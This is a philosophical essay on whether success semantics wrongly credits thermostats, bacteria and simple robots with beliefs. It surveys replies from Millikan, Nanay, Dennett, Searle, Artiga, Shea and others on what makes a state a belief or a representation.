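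He therefore added that the outcome must still satisfy and reinforce no matter how much the agent's perception improved. If the woman could tell the difference, imitations would no longer satisfy her, so they are not what she wants. Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that this is circular, because we have to know what someone wants before we can say what counts as an improvement.

Shojaeenejad considers replying on Whyte's behalf that an improvement is just an increased ability to tell things apart. This avoids the obvious circularity but makes too many abilities relevant. Being able to distinguish microscopic events has no bearing on a desire for cherries, and a sharper sense of taste might leave the woman wanting only one kind of cherry, which would change her desire. The reply also doesn't help with the case of force-feeding.

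The robot shows the same problem more clearly. Suppose a metal plate removes the low-battery marker without charging the battery. It is then unclear whether the robot wants the dock or anything that removes the marker. With better sensors it could tell docks from plates, but it could also tell a clean dock from a dusty one. We count the first distinction as relevant and the second as irrelevant only because we have already decided that the robot wants to charge.

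Chandler's own objection is that the three steps cannot be carried out in order. Suppose the desire to eat chocolate is basic, and we want to know the content of the belief that makes someone go to the fridge. The same belief can also combine with their desire to leave some chocolate to their grandchildren. The belief clause refers to any desire the belief could combine with, so we cannot apply it until we know what this second desire is for. But the second desire is not basic, so we need the belief's content to find out what it is for. If the belief combined only with the basic desire, we could settle its content, but we could not then use it to work out what any other desire is for.

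This defeats the step-by-step procedure, though perhaps not the theory. One could instead look for a single assignment of contents that satisfies all three principles together, with the basic desires held fixed. That would at least rule out replacing "cookies" with "cabbages" throughout, if the desire for cookies is basic, but more than one assignment might still remain.

Chandler's problem does not arise for the robot, because its states combine with one basic desire and no others. The first two steps therefore give those states content, and the third is unnecessary. This matters for the liberality objection because the procedure works best for the sort of system that the defender hoped to exclude.

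### Wanting a taste

Shojaeenejad repairs Whyte's account by starting from different desires. The desire for cherries is not basic, because whether it goes away depends on whether the woman believes she has eaten cherries. But imitation cherries do fulfil a desire for a cherry-like taste, and the taste satisfies her whether or not she has any belief about it. An infant with no opinions about its own wants can have such a desire. These "immediate desires" are typically sensory inclinations, such as wanting a certain taste or wanting a pain to stop.

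Force-feeding is less of a problem on this version. If the woman had done something to bring about the taste, getting it would have made her more likely to do that again, so the tendency to reinforce is present even when there is no action to reinforce.

The rest of the mind is then built up in levels. Immediate desires fix the contents of the simplest beliefs, those beliefs fix the contents of slightly more complex desires, and so on. This avoids Chandler's difficulty, because the simplest beliefs get their content from immediate desires alone. But it also means that the phrase "any desire", which was supposed to exclude systems with a single goal, no longer applies at the lowest level. The states at this level would represent things like a small red object within reach, so they may be closer to perceptions than to beliefs.

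Whether the repair excludes the robot depends on what an immediate desire can be for. If it must be for an experience, the robot has no immediate desires unless it feels something. That might be the right answer, but it depends on a view about which things are conscious, and success semantics does not supply one. Shojaeenejad's definition is broader, since it applies to "some state of a system" and does not mention experience, so a desire for a charged battery would count as immediate. The defender has to choose between a purely causal account of desire, which admits the robot, and an account that excludes the robot but leaves experience, a good part of the mind, unexplained.

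### States that describe and direct at once

One could instead accept that a bacterium has no desires and ask what sort of state it has in place of a belief. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that someone can use the same grocery list as a guide to what to buy or as a record of what they have bought. If the list does not match the contents of the bag, the mistake is in the bag in the first case and in the list in the second. A desire is like the shopping list, and a belief is like the record.

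Millikan argues that some representations both describe and direct, and calls them "pushmi-pullyu representations" after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call describes because it works as it should only if there is food there, and it directs because its function is to make the chicks come and eat. It produces the movement directly, presumably without the chicks first forming a belief that there is food over there, consulting a desire to eat, and working out what to do.

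This description suits the simple systems well. A bacterium's low level of phosphorylated CheY means both that there is more food ahead and that the cell should keep going. A thermostat's closed switch means both that the room is too cold and that the heating should be on. Neither system needs a separate desire, because the state already includes the instruction.

It also gives a reason for denying that these states are beliefs. A pure description and a pure goal are each useless until combined with the other, so an animal that has either must be capable of at least simple practical inference. Millikan concludes that states that both describe and direct are more primitive than beliefs and desires, and are not just a belief and a desire joined together. People have them too. An intention to go to the dentist on Tuesday directs a person to go, and also gives them the information they need to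 avoid planning anything else for that morning.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, discusses a rat that presses a lever when a light comes on, but only if it is hungry. The rat's state still counts as describing and directing at once, because the response is nearly automatic. The same seems true of a thermostat, whose response depends on its dial setting much as the rat's depends on hunger.

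Millikan's proposal thus excludes bacteria and thermostats from belief while allowing that they may represent things. It also partly explains belief, as the result of separating the describing role from the directing role. But Artiga argues that Millikan's own version of teleosemantics doesn't allow this separation. On that theory, one mechanism produces each representation and another uses it. The second mechanism has the function of producing some effect, and some condition has to hold for it to do so in the normal way. The condition gives the representation a descriptive content, and the effect gives it a directive one. So every representation has both, and there could be no pure beliefs or desires.

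The natural reply is that a state loses its directive content when it no longer has one particular effect. My belief that it is raining, for example, leads to no particular action until I want something. Artiga answers that descriptive content depends on effects too. If a state is not supposed to help produce any particular set of effects, nothing determines which condition it describes.

Success semantics seems better placed here than Millikan's theory. The woman's belief has no single effect, but it has a definite effect in combination with each of her desires, and the belief clause determines the belief's content by comparing these combinations. Whyte's principle therefore allows a state to have content without being an instruction. This helps only if the woman has desires separate from her beliefs, so the explanation of belief still depends on the explanation of desire.

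Ward (2026) would be stricter about the directive half as well. On this view, a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can contribute to an outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour, since we posit such states to explain how a system reaches the same result in varying conditions. The closed switch always does the same thing, so it would direct the heating only in the sense that any cause directs its effect.

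### The last step before action

Nanay gives up the claim that success semantics is a theory of belief and restricts it to pragmatic representations, the states that immediately guide an action. He does this because a true belief may not help someone whose other beliefs are badly wrong. Knowing where the cookies are does not help a person who is confused about how cupboards work. But a state that correctly guides the hand to an apple makes a successful grasp more likely whatever else the person thinks.

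To find the content of such a state, we need to know which action to look at. Getting the apple's position and size right makes the person more likely to grasp the apple. It also makes them more likely to reach it, but reaching is only a part of grasping. Getting these right doesn't by itself make lifting more likely, since the person may be wrong about how to lift apples. Nanay therefore selects the largest action whose chance of success the state raises regardless of what else is in the person's mind, which here is grasping. The state's content is whatever condition raises that chance.

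Such contents are fairly thin. Cary Grant's real name was Archibald Leach, so slapping Cary Grant and slapping Archibald Leach take the same movement. Nanay accepts that the same state guides the hand in both cases. It represents where the man's face is and how far away, but not who he is, which is represented by beliefs and earlier intentions.

Nanay's proposal is a mixed success as a reply to the liberality objection. His formula refers to the success of an action rather than the fulfilment of a desire, so it drops the one requirement that kept the thermostat out. Its scope is limited instead by the description of these states as the immediate mental antecedents of action. For Nanay, an action differs from a mere bodily movement because a mental state triggers or accompanies it. A bacterium's run is therefore an action only if the chemical state behind it is mental. The theory cannot settle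 whether it is, because it assigns contents only to states that already qualify as mental antecedents of action.

Foxall and Pinheiro (2022) raise the question in a footnote to *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, using the example of a robot that can pick up a cup. One could deny that the robot acts. If it does act, then either it has mental events and representations of some kind, or action does not require them. Foxall and Pinheiro do not pursue the question further, but each answer depends on a view about minds that the formula does not provide.

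Their main objection is that researchers can find out what a pragmatic representation says only by asking people what they believe, so psychology cannot do without beliefs. This seems too pessimistic. An experimenter could move the apple, change its size or fit the person with distorting goggles, and see which errors make the grasp fail. The same method works on a chicken, which cannot report anything.

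Shojaeenejad thinks the restriction is unnecessary, because we can apply the idea of a raised chance of success to whole sets of beliefs and then ask what each belief contributes. If that works, success semantics is again a theory of belief, but it also needs an account of desire again, so the problem of the robot returns. If we keep Nanay's restriction, the theory no longer implies that bacteria have beliefs, but it no longer explains what makes the woman's state a belief that there are cookies in the cupboard.

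## Could one simply accept that thermostats and bacteria have beliefs?

The liberality objection assumes that thermostats, bacteria and flytraps do not have beliefs. If they do, success semantics is right about them and needs no repair. Several writers have accepted that they do, or something like it, with positions ranging from real beliefs in a thermostat to a limiting case of representation in a bacterium.

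### McCarthy's test for ascribing beliefs

McCarthy goes furthest, ascribing three beliefs to a thermostat. He holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Such ascriptions are most straightforward for things we understand well, such as thermostats, but most useful when we hardly know how something works. Even an engineer with a program's complete code may be unable to observe its current state, or may find that simulating it would take a billion times too long. "It believes that the flight is full" might then be the best summary of what the engineer knows.

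Ascribing beliefs even to a thermostat can be useful when explaining it to a child. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, imagines telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child already knows what being fooled is and so can work out what will happen.

McCarthy ascribes mental qualities one at a time. He refuses to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities", so his thermostat can have beliefs without feelings or a sense of humour. This makes his claim more modest than it sounds, but it is not clear that the thermostat passes his own test, which requires an ascription to express the same information about a machine as it does about a person. When we say that a woman believes the room is too cold, we also convey that she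 would probably say so if asked, might put on a sweater, and would think again if shown a thermometer. Saying it of a thermostat conveys little more than that the switch is closed, so at best the two statements share some information.

### Dennett's improved thermostat

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what an object will do. We can predict from its physical make-up, or from its design, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third way, the "intentional stance", is to treat the object as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a believer is simply a system whose behaviour this method predicts "reliably and voluminously". He applies the method to people, to clams that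 stay shut while they believe there is danger, and to thermostats.

The method of predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires seems to work on anything. A lectern, for example, stays where it is, just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the method gives us no new predictions about it. We already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit.

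An engineer who understands a thermostat learns nothing new from the method either. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict human beings particle by particle. If belief is only an aid to prediction, people would seem not to be believers from the Martians' point of view. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors and still miss a pattern. Countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, and that pattern exists whether or not anybody notices it.

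In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes a pattern real with six pictures of 900 dots each. A program drew the same row of black squares every time, but added different amounts of random noise, from 1% to 50%. When there is little noise, one can describe the dots briefly by saying where the squares are and listing the exceptions. At 50% noise, no description is shorter than a list of all 900 dots, so the pattern is gone. Beliefs are real in the same sense if describing people by their beliefs is much shorter than describing their particles and still predicts most of what they do.

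By this standard, a thermostat barely qualifies. "It closes the switch at 19.5 °C and opens it at 20.5 °C" is about as short as any description in terms of beliefs, and it predicts the behaviour at least as well. The belief description also applies to thermostats with different mechanisms, but so does the word "thermostat". And since the device only turns the heating on and off, it has little behaviour to predict "voluminously".

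Dennett calls the thermostat a degenerate case. He first grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the boiler is on, but then denies that they have most of that content. The device has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and with different attachments the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Strictly, it believes only that some A is too F, and its internal organisation does not determine what A and F are.

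Dennett then improves the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose its own fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. With each addition, its states draw on more evidence and support more conclusions, and it could do fewer other jobs without being a different device. Eventually we cannot imagine any other setting in which it would work, and Dennett concludes that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He sees "no magic moment" at which a simple thermostat becomes a system that really represents its surroundings.

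Success semantics needs a range of actions to compare in order to give a state a definite content, and these improvements also provide that range. The same state might lead the improved thermostat to run the boiler, order more fuel or seal a draughty window. On both theories, then, content becomes more definite as a device becomes more versatile.

### Full representations and limiting cases

Artiga is as generous about representation as Dennett is about belief. He argues that many detectors are full representations, not just borderline ones, because they can be false and because treating them as representations helps to explain behaviour and suggests useful research. For instance, researchers who treated a cricket's ultrasound-sensitive cell as signalling something asked which part of its activity carried the signal, and found that it was bursts of firing rather than isolated spikes. Critics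 mostly dispute the claim that treating detectors as representations helps to explain behaviour.

False representations are easy to produce in ants, which carry their dead out of the nest when they detect certain chemicals. In an experiment described in Artiga's *Liberal Representationalism* (2016), researchers put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, and workers carried 90% of them to the refuse pile.

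It does not follow that the workers believed the pupae were dead. Artiga contrasts detectors with beliefs and holds only that both have content in the full sense, as a postcard and an encyclopaedia are both fully pieces of writing.

Millikan is more cautious. In a passage that de Souza Filho quotes, she writes that bacteria and honeybees have intentionality, the property of being about something, "in the sort of way that zero is a number", and she calls them the most humble limiting cases. The comparison does not quite support her caution, because zero is as much a number as seven is. Mathematicians count zero as a number because arithmetic works better that way, and a similar reason would support Artiga's view as well as Millikan's. McCarthy also compares simple cases to zero and one, but he is discussing belief and Millikan is discussing representation.

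Artiga's and Millikan's positions permit a two-tier view, on which bacteria and flytraps may have states with content, but beliefs form an upper tier that requires something more. Papineau (2016) treats frogs this way in *Teleosemantics*. A frog has separate visual channels for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and jumping away from looming threats, and damage to its visual system can remove one ability while sparing the others. Papineau infers that frogs have no integrated system in which belief-like states serve desires, yet he holds that the signal behind a tongue strike represents a flying insect in a certain direction. He also describes success semantics as a theory of belief-desire systems in particular, so for him it belongs to the upper tier.

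On this view, a bacterium can represent that there is more food ahead without believing it. Thermostats fit the view less well, because their functions do not come from natural selection. The lower tier also includes some odd members, such as hormones. Artiga accepts them, pointing out that biologists already describe hormones as chemical messengers and compare them to nerve signals. He hopes to exclude the level of oxygen in the blood by distinguishing between giving someone food and giving them a signal that there is food. Food is useful in itself, but a signal is useful mainly because of what it represents. Oxygen is more like the food, because muscles use it up.

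The two-tier view still needs an account of what puts a state in the upper tier. Papineau's integrated system is one proposal, but like his earlier contrast between people and insects, it is not derived from the idea of success.

### Searle's reply to McCarthy

The philosopher John Searle denied that thermostats literally have beliefs in the same sense as people do. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle 1980) mainly argues that running the right program is not enough for understanding, but it also responds to McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. Searle acknowledges that he asserts his answer without arguing for it. He holds that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and that thermostats and telephones do not, so any theory that denies these facts is false.

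Searle does give some reasons. He says that beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and that the "hunk of metal on the wall" cannot have beliefs of any of these kinds. He also complains that if McCarthy is right, "the mind is everywhere", whereas we wanted to know how minds differ from thermostats and livers. He explains talk of what thermostats perceive as metaphor, which comes naturally to us because tools are extensions of our purposes.

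The list of qualities proves little, because an infant presumably has no superstitious beliefs but may well have some beliefs. McCarthy answered the objection that mind would be everywhere by saying that he had never ascribed beliefs to all machinery, and certainly not to telephones and light switches. He thought we should ascribe them only where this is the best way to express what somebody knows about a system. Theories of representation don't count everything as a representation either. Artiga points out that teleosemantics does not imply that smoke represents fire or that tree rings represent a tree's age, because no mechanism evolved to produce smoke or tree rings for another mechanism to use.

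But Searle's complaint doesn't depend on the mind being everywhere. Even if we call both the closed switch and the woman's state beliefs, they still differ greatly, and that difference is much of what we wanted a theory of belief to explain. Accepting that thermostats have beliefs leaves the difference unexplained and means we need a new word for it.

Searle's point about metaphor does not cover bacteria, which are not normally anyone's tools. His remarks about animals are more relevant. He suggests that we find it natural to ascribe mental states to dogs and apes because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because their bodies are made of similar stuff to ours. A bacterium is at least a living cell, but biologists can make sense of its swimming by describing its receptors and motors.

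### What are intuitions about simple systems worth?

Searle treats it as a fact that thermostats have no beliefs, but his evidence seems to be that this is obvious. De Souza Filho doubts that there is a stable intuition about the simplest cases, since some people find intuitive what others find counterintuitive. He prefers to ask whether calling a state a representation explains anything. Yet when he sets out the liberality objection, he too calls some states "clearly not representational", which sounds like an appeal to intuition unless the explanatory test excludes them on its own.

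The doubt is more convincing about representation than about belief. "Representation" is partly a technical term, and scientists apply it to things as simple as activity in the retina, so it matters little if a new application sounds strange. "Belief" is an everyday word, so if a theory ascribes beliefs to many things that people would not seriously call believers, it may be a theory of something other than belief.

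People say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is hot, but we can test how seriously they mean it by checking whether they draw the same conclusions as they would about a person. If a candle had fooled a woman into thinking the room was hot, we could correct her by telling her about the candle. Nobody tries this with a thermostat near a candle, which suggests that people mean only that the candle has warmed its sensor.

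The intuition that thermostats have no beliefs may also arise because they presumably feel nothing. It would then be good evidence only if belief requires feeling. But Dennett's improved thermostat presumably feels nothing either, and it is much less absurd to say that it believes the room is cold. So the intuition seems to depend at least partly on what the device can do, which is relevant to belief on almost any theory.

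Artiga treats a counterintuitive result as one disadvantage of a theory, to be weighed against advantages such as unifying many cases. That seems better than rejecting a theory because of a single intuition, as Searle does. The disadvantage is small if the theory implies that a hormone represents something, but considerably larger if it implies that a thermostat has beliefs.

### Could belief come in degrees?

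Perhaps a thermostat has beliefs only to a very slight degree. "Degree" here refers to how far a state counts as a belief, not how confident the believer is. Dennett holds that thermostats and people differ in degree, but so greatly that understanding how a thermostat works tells us very little about how a person works.

Dennett's discussion suggests at least two ways to measure the degree to which a system has beliefs: how much we gain by predicting it from its beliefs and desires, and how hard it would be to give it a different job without changing its organisation. The two measures can give different results. Asking what a chess computer is trying to do may be the only practical way to predict its moves, so it scores high on the first measure. But it scores low on the second, because it has so little contact with the world that it would work just as well if its "pieces" stood for soldiers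 in a battle with the same rules.

Millhouse (2021) suggests measuring how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system fits the pattern well, a short program can interpret it. By this measure alone, a thermostat might score better than a person, since "closed means too cold" is about as short as an interpretation can be. To measure how belief-like a system is, we would also have to say how rich the pattern must be.

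Even if we agreed on a scale, something could be on it without having beliefs. No single millimetre makes an adult tall, but an adult who measures 1.2 metres is not even slightly tall. Likewise, Dennett may be right that no single improvement turns a thermostat into a believer, even if the simple thermostat has no beliefs at all. Searle's starting point is therefore compatible with a gradual transition, as long as the boundary is vague.

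Success semantics does not yet supply a scale. A state either has a success condition or lacks one, and the closed switch has one just as the woman's belief does. The most natural scale to add is the range of desires and actions a state can combine with, which is tiny for the switch and very large for the woman's belief. The belief clause already refers to this range, but only to work out what a belief is about, so using it to decide what counts as a belief would change the theory.

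## Does calling a state a belief explain anything that the causal story leaves out?

Scientists attribute representations to rats and people because this helps explain their behavior. If attributing one to a bacterium explained nothing, that would be a better reason not to do so than the oddity of the idea. De Souza Filho therefore proposes counting a state as a representation only if doing so explains something we could not explain otherwise. We can apply the same test to belief, and a state that passes the test for representation might still fail the one for belief.

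### Burge and Rescorla on the magnetic bacterium

In Dretske's simplified example, the alignment of a bacterium's magnetic crystals guides it to oxygen-poor water. Tyler Burge argued in 2010 that we can explain this fully without mentioning content. The crystals respond to magnetic forces, their biological function is to get the cell to oxygen-poor water, and in normal conditions such water lies in the direction of the field. Burge concluded that calling the alignment a representation "contributes nothing to explanation". In 2013, Michael Rescorla similarly called it "an explanatory flourish" to describe the alignment as "inaccurate" wherever the field fails to lead to oxygen-poor water. He argued that we learn nothing more from this description once we have the biochemistry.

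Burge's version is harder to answer than Rescorla's. His account distinguishes a cell that reaches safe water from one that a bar magnet leads to its death, because it mentions a function and normal conditions. The magnet made the conditions abnormal, so the crystals did not perform their function. A purely biochemical account does not distinguish the two cells, since the same chemistry is at work in both.

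Artiga restates the charge as an argument about detectors in general:

1. A state is a representation only if assuming that it is one has some explanatory value.
2. We can explain detectors completely in other terms, such as correlations and biological functions.
3. If we can explain something completely in other terms, then assuming that it involves representations has no explanatory value.
4. Therefore, detectors are not representations.

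Premise 3 is plausible because a complete explanation seems to make any other explanation redundant. Suppose meteorologists have fully explained why it rained in Paris last Monday by citing air pressure, wind and temperature. Adding that God wanted it to rain explains nothing more. Premise 2 is hard for naturalists to reject, because they hope to explain all content in other terms.

If success semantics is true, the same argument would also seem to show that people have no beliefs. We could explain the woman's trip to the cupboard by describing her inner states, what they cause and when the resulting actions succeed, without using the word "belief". It would then follow that she has no belief about the cookies. De Souza Filho notes that one can remove the word "representation" from any naturalistic theory in this way, by replacing it with whatever the theory says representation consists in.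 A critic could reply that human beliefs do not consist in anything simpler, but that is an objection to naturalistic theories in general and has little to do with bacteria.

### When two explanations do not compete

Artiga's main reply is that premise 3 holds only if the two explanations are independent. We can explain why a heated balloon expands by saying that its molecules are moving faster. That doesn't make temperature irrelevant, because the temperature of a gas just is how energetically its molecules move. God's wishes, by contrast, would be separate from the weather. According to teleosemantics, being a representation is like temperature, because it just is having certain functions and standing in certain relations to the world. An explanation that cites those functions therefore already cites a representation, under another description. Artiga concludes that the argument can't show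 that teleosemantics is false, because it assumes so from the start.

Artiga also questions premise 1, arguing that representations must explain something in the central cases, but mentioning them need not be useful in every case. For some purposes, the chemistry of a simple mechanism may be more informative, even if the mechanism contains a representation.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, considers a critic who accepts that certain functions and correlations regularly occur together and jointly explain success and failure, but who refuses to call the result representation. Shea replies that this critic has conceded everything that matters, leaving only "a dispute about the appropriateness of the label". De Souza Filho cites this remark in defending naturalistic theories against Burge. But the combination Shea describes requires a system to produce the same outcome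 in response to a range of inputs. Shea denies that the magnetic bacterium does this, and so agrees with Burge about the bacterium.

Artiga's reply is sound, but it gives no reason to think that teleosemantics, or a similar theory such as success semantics, is true, and it works for bad theories as well as good ones. Suppose someone claims that to believe something just is to be denser than water. Explaining a stone's sinking by its density would then not compete with explaining it by its beliefs. The theory would still be absurd, because density is not what we mean by belief. So even when two explanations do not compete, we have to ask whether the theory has identified belief with the right property.

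This matters more for belief than for the partly technical notion of representation. Calling the alignment of the crystals a belief would falsely imply that it responds to new evidence and could lead to other actions, unless we were using the word in a new sense. To justify calling the state a belief, we have to show that it behaves enough like one, and showing that it has a function doesn't do this.

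Neither Artiga nor Shea claims otherwise. Artiga defends only the view that detectors are representations. Shea sets beliefs and desires aside at the start of his book, and suggests that what determines their content might depend on consciousness or on the practice of giving and assessing reasons.

### Explaining success and failure

Success semantics can answer the charge of idleness because, for Frank Ramsey and Whyte, the truth of a belief helps explain why an action succeeds, and not only why a body moved. De Souza Filho gives the example of an animal that runs from a predator. A complete wiring diagram could trace every step from the light reaching the animal's eyes to the movement of its legs, but those steps would be the same if the light were the same and everything else around the animal were different. The diagram therefore doesn't show whether the animal escaped from a predator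 or wasted its energy running from a shadow. To explain that, we have to mention what the animal was trying to achieve and whether there was a predator.

The gap is easier to see in cases of failure, such as the traps Artiga describes, which lure male clothes moths with the scent of a female. There is no female in the trap to cause the moth to fly into it. Correlation doesn't single out females either, because the scent is also correlated with night-time, and there may be more traps around than females. The evolved function of the moth's response, which is to bring it to females, does single them out. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a bare chain of causes is enough. But Burge can cite the same function without mentioning content, so against him Artiga still needs the argument that the two explanations are really one.

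By this standard, the thermostat's content does explain something. Running the heating brings the room to 20 °C because the room was below 20 °C, and the blanket control in the cold draught overheats the bed because the room was not cold. But the explanation is thin. Shea reports that Peter Godfrey-Smith likens some explanations of this kind to saying that a sleeping pill works because it has the power to send people to sleep. Success semantics seems especially open to this complaint. If a state's content is defined as the condition under which the behaviour succeeds, "the heating worked because the switch's content was true" means little more than "the heating worked because the condition for its working was met".

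Shea thinks such explanations are not quite empty, and that they improve if we also require the state to carry information about the condition. We then have a reason to expect the condition to hold when the state occurs. A thermostat's switch also meets this requirement, since it usually closes when the room is cold.

The explanation becomes more substantial when a state guides many different actions. Shea notes that rats can reach a baited place from various starting points and by various routes. Suppose we work out from several runs through a maze that one of a rat's states means that the food is in the north-east corner. We can then use this content to explain why the rat succeeds when we release it somewhere new. The explanation is informative because we didn't use that run to work out the content. The thermostat only turns the heating on or off, so it has no new kinds of action to explain.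 The woman's belief about the cookies can explain an even wider range of new actions than the rat's state can.

De Souza Filho doubts that explaining success is enough to justify talk of representation. He describes a kind of explanation between the purely causal and the content-based, in which a state has a goal but doesn't represent anything. A paramecium swims away from light, and doing so serves a biological goal. These two facts seem to explain its success just as well as the claim that it represents the light. He concludes that success is only part of what content has to explain, and adds a requirement about recognising the same thing through different stimuli.

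### What do the behaviours have in common?

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter rule, under which we may explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and goals only if doing so unites a range of behaviours that no single mechanism explains. If one mechanism explains them all, we should cite it instead.

The thermostat fails this test. Every time it turns on the heating, the same metal strip has bent in the same way and closed the same switch, so "it thinks the room is too cold" groups together exactly the same occasions as "the strip has closed the switch".

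The rat does better. If we looked only at its legs, we would see a jumble of movements at different speeds and in different directions. Shea compares this to watching a teenager's thumbs during a phone game without seeing the screen. The thumb movements make sense only once we see what they do to the character in the game. Similarly, a list of the rat's movements would miss that its runs all take it to the place where it has found food. Shea calls this "bridging", because one inner state connects many patterns of stimulation with one thing in the world, or many movements with one outcome. Kim Sterelny makes a similar point using Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's distinction between explaining how something happened and explaining why it would have happened anyway.

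De Souza Filho argues that we can recognise different behaviours as attempts at the same result without mentioning any representation, because the result unites them. This is right, and wanting food explains why all of the rat's runs end at food. But it does not explain why the rat turns left at one junction and right at another, or why it keeps going to the old corner after someone has moved the food. To explain these, we also need to mention where the rat takes the food to be.

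A harder problem for Bennett's rule is how to count mechanisms. Shea imagines a thermostat with two sensors, one for sunlight and one for heat, which can adjust both a radiator valve and an air vent. No single sensor or output unites what it does, but one small circuit connects all the parts, and we could call that circuit a single mechanism. But then the rat's enormously complicated brain might also count as a single mechanism, and the rule would exclude the rat as well. The sensible reading is probably that a mechanism unites some behaviours only if describing it shows what they have in common, which makes the rule a matter of degree. An engineer can explain the circuit in a few sentences that make clear why the valve and the vent work together. We have no such description of the rat's neurons, and even if we did, it might not show why all those leg movements belong together.

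Shea similarly thinks that the improved thermostat may well have states with content, but that we gain little or nothing by mentioning them, because a causal account of its inputs and outputs does nearly as well. He contrasts it with a computer-guided missile, which can hit its target under so many different conditions that describing its representations may be practically indispensable.

A small amount of unity is not enough for belief. Shea also describes a plant that closes its flowers at night and can detect evening by both the fall in temperature and the fading light. He accepts that the plant may represent the time of day. If uniting two cues were enough for belief, the plant would believe that it is evening.

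### Does the state do the work of a representation?

The contemporary philosopher William Ramsey (not Frank Ramsey) argues that a theory of representation has to explain how a state serves as a representation inside a system. He calls this the "job description challenge". Showing that something reliably sets the state off and that the state then reliably causes something else is not enough, because the same is true of a rifle's firing pin. Pulling the trigger releases the pin, and the pin sets off the charge. We could say that the pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger and tells the cartridge to fire, but this would only relabel the steps.

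A thermostat's closed switch looks very much like the firing pin. Saying that the switch represents the cold gives another name to a step we already understood.

Ramsey accepts at least two ways in which a state can serve as a representation. One is to be an input or output of a computation. Numbers are abstract, so an adding machine has to work with symbols that stand for them. We can understand how the machine adds only if we treat the symbols as standing for numbers. The other way is to be part of an inner model, such as a map, that is similar in structure to the thing it represents and that the system uses in its place.

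Rats seem to have such a map. To explain how rats find their way through mazes, the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that they use "cognitive maps". Aizawa recounts in *Evidence for Representation* that in 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from cells in the rat's hippocampus that they took to represent its position and orientation. Each of these "place cells" is most active when the rat is in one part of its surroundings, and together they cover the whole area. According to Shea, the rat can also activate them without moving, to work out the shortest route. Their activity then concerns places the rat might go rather than its current location. This is a good example of using one thing to stand in for another, and nothing in a thermostat or a rifle resembles it.

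It does not follow that thermostats represent nothing. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* presents the inner-model account as giving sufficient conditions for representation, and leaves open that there are other ways to represent. A system without an inner model might therefore still represent something.

Artiga argues that detectors meet Ramsey's demand because they serve as inputs and outputs. In Artiga's view, to understand how a cricket avoids bats, we have to suppose that one set of nerve cells represents ultrasound and another represents bats. But the comparison with the adding machine is not very close. Adding is something one does with numbers, so we cannot describe the machine's task without saying what its symbols stand for, whereas we can describe steering away from bats without attributing content to anything in the cricket. Artiga replies that the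 task need only concern something in the outside world. But keeping a room at 20 °C also does, so on this reading the thermostat would meet the demand too, and the demand would exclude very little.

Ramsey has since made the demand stricter. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, summarise a paper in which John Krakauer and Ramsey argue that neuroscientists often overstate what they gain by positing representations. They argue that we can often explain and predict just as much by treating a neural state as a cause between stimulus and response. In their view, evidence that a state is a representation should depend partly on how the system uses it in further computations.

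Even the rat's map shows only that the rat represents its surroundings. To show that it has beliefs, we would need a job description for belief, which would presumably say more about how one state affects others. Sprevak and Fallon also describe a more recent argument by Shea that an agent's representations have to be reasonably coherent, and that the agent needs some mechanism to keep them so. Our usual notion of belief seems to involve something similar. If the woman finds an empty packet in the bin, she can't calmly go on believing that there are cookies in the cupboard. A simple thermostat has no second state that could conflict with the first.

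### Could one settle the question by looking inside?

We would not need to ask whether representations explain anything if scientists could observe them. Thomson and Piccinini argued in 2018 that neuroscientists now can and do. In 2022, Nanay argued that we should accept representations as real because experimenters can manipulate them, whether or not any particular theory of representation is correct. He was following the philosopher Ian Hacking, who said that electrons are real if you can spray them.

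Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, rejects both arguments. The most common brain scans measure changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer neural activity. An electrode can record a single neuron's activity more directly, but the recording does not show what the activity is about. Thomson and Piccinini themselves say that a neural signal counts as a representation only if it has content and plays a suitable role in guiding behaviour. Researchers therefore need a theory of content to tell whether a signal qualifies.

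Drayson makes a similar point about manipulation. In the experiments that Nanay cites, researchers changed an object's size or position, measured how people's hands moved, and inferred that a representation had changed. Other researchers intervened in the brain directly. They electrically stimulated cells in monkeys that respond to motion in a particular direction, and the monkeys moved their eyes in that direction more often. But a sceptic can accept this effect and still deny that the cells represent anything. Drayson concludes that we should believe in neural representations only if our best-supported theories posit them. Aizawa defends this sort of inference as normal scientific practice, using Tolman's maps as an example.

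If Drayson is right, better instruments will not settle whether bacteria have representations. Burge and Artiga could agree about every molecule in the cell and still disagree about whether it represents anything. The same is true of belief, perhaps more obviously, since nobody expects to observe a belief with an instrument.

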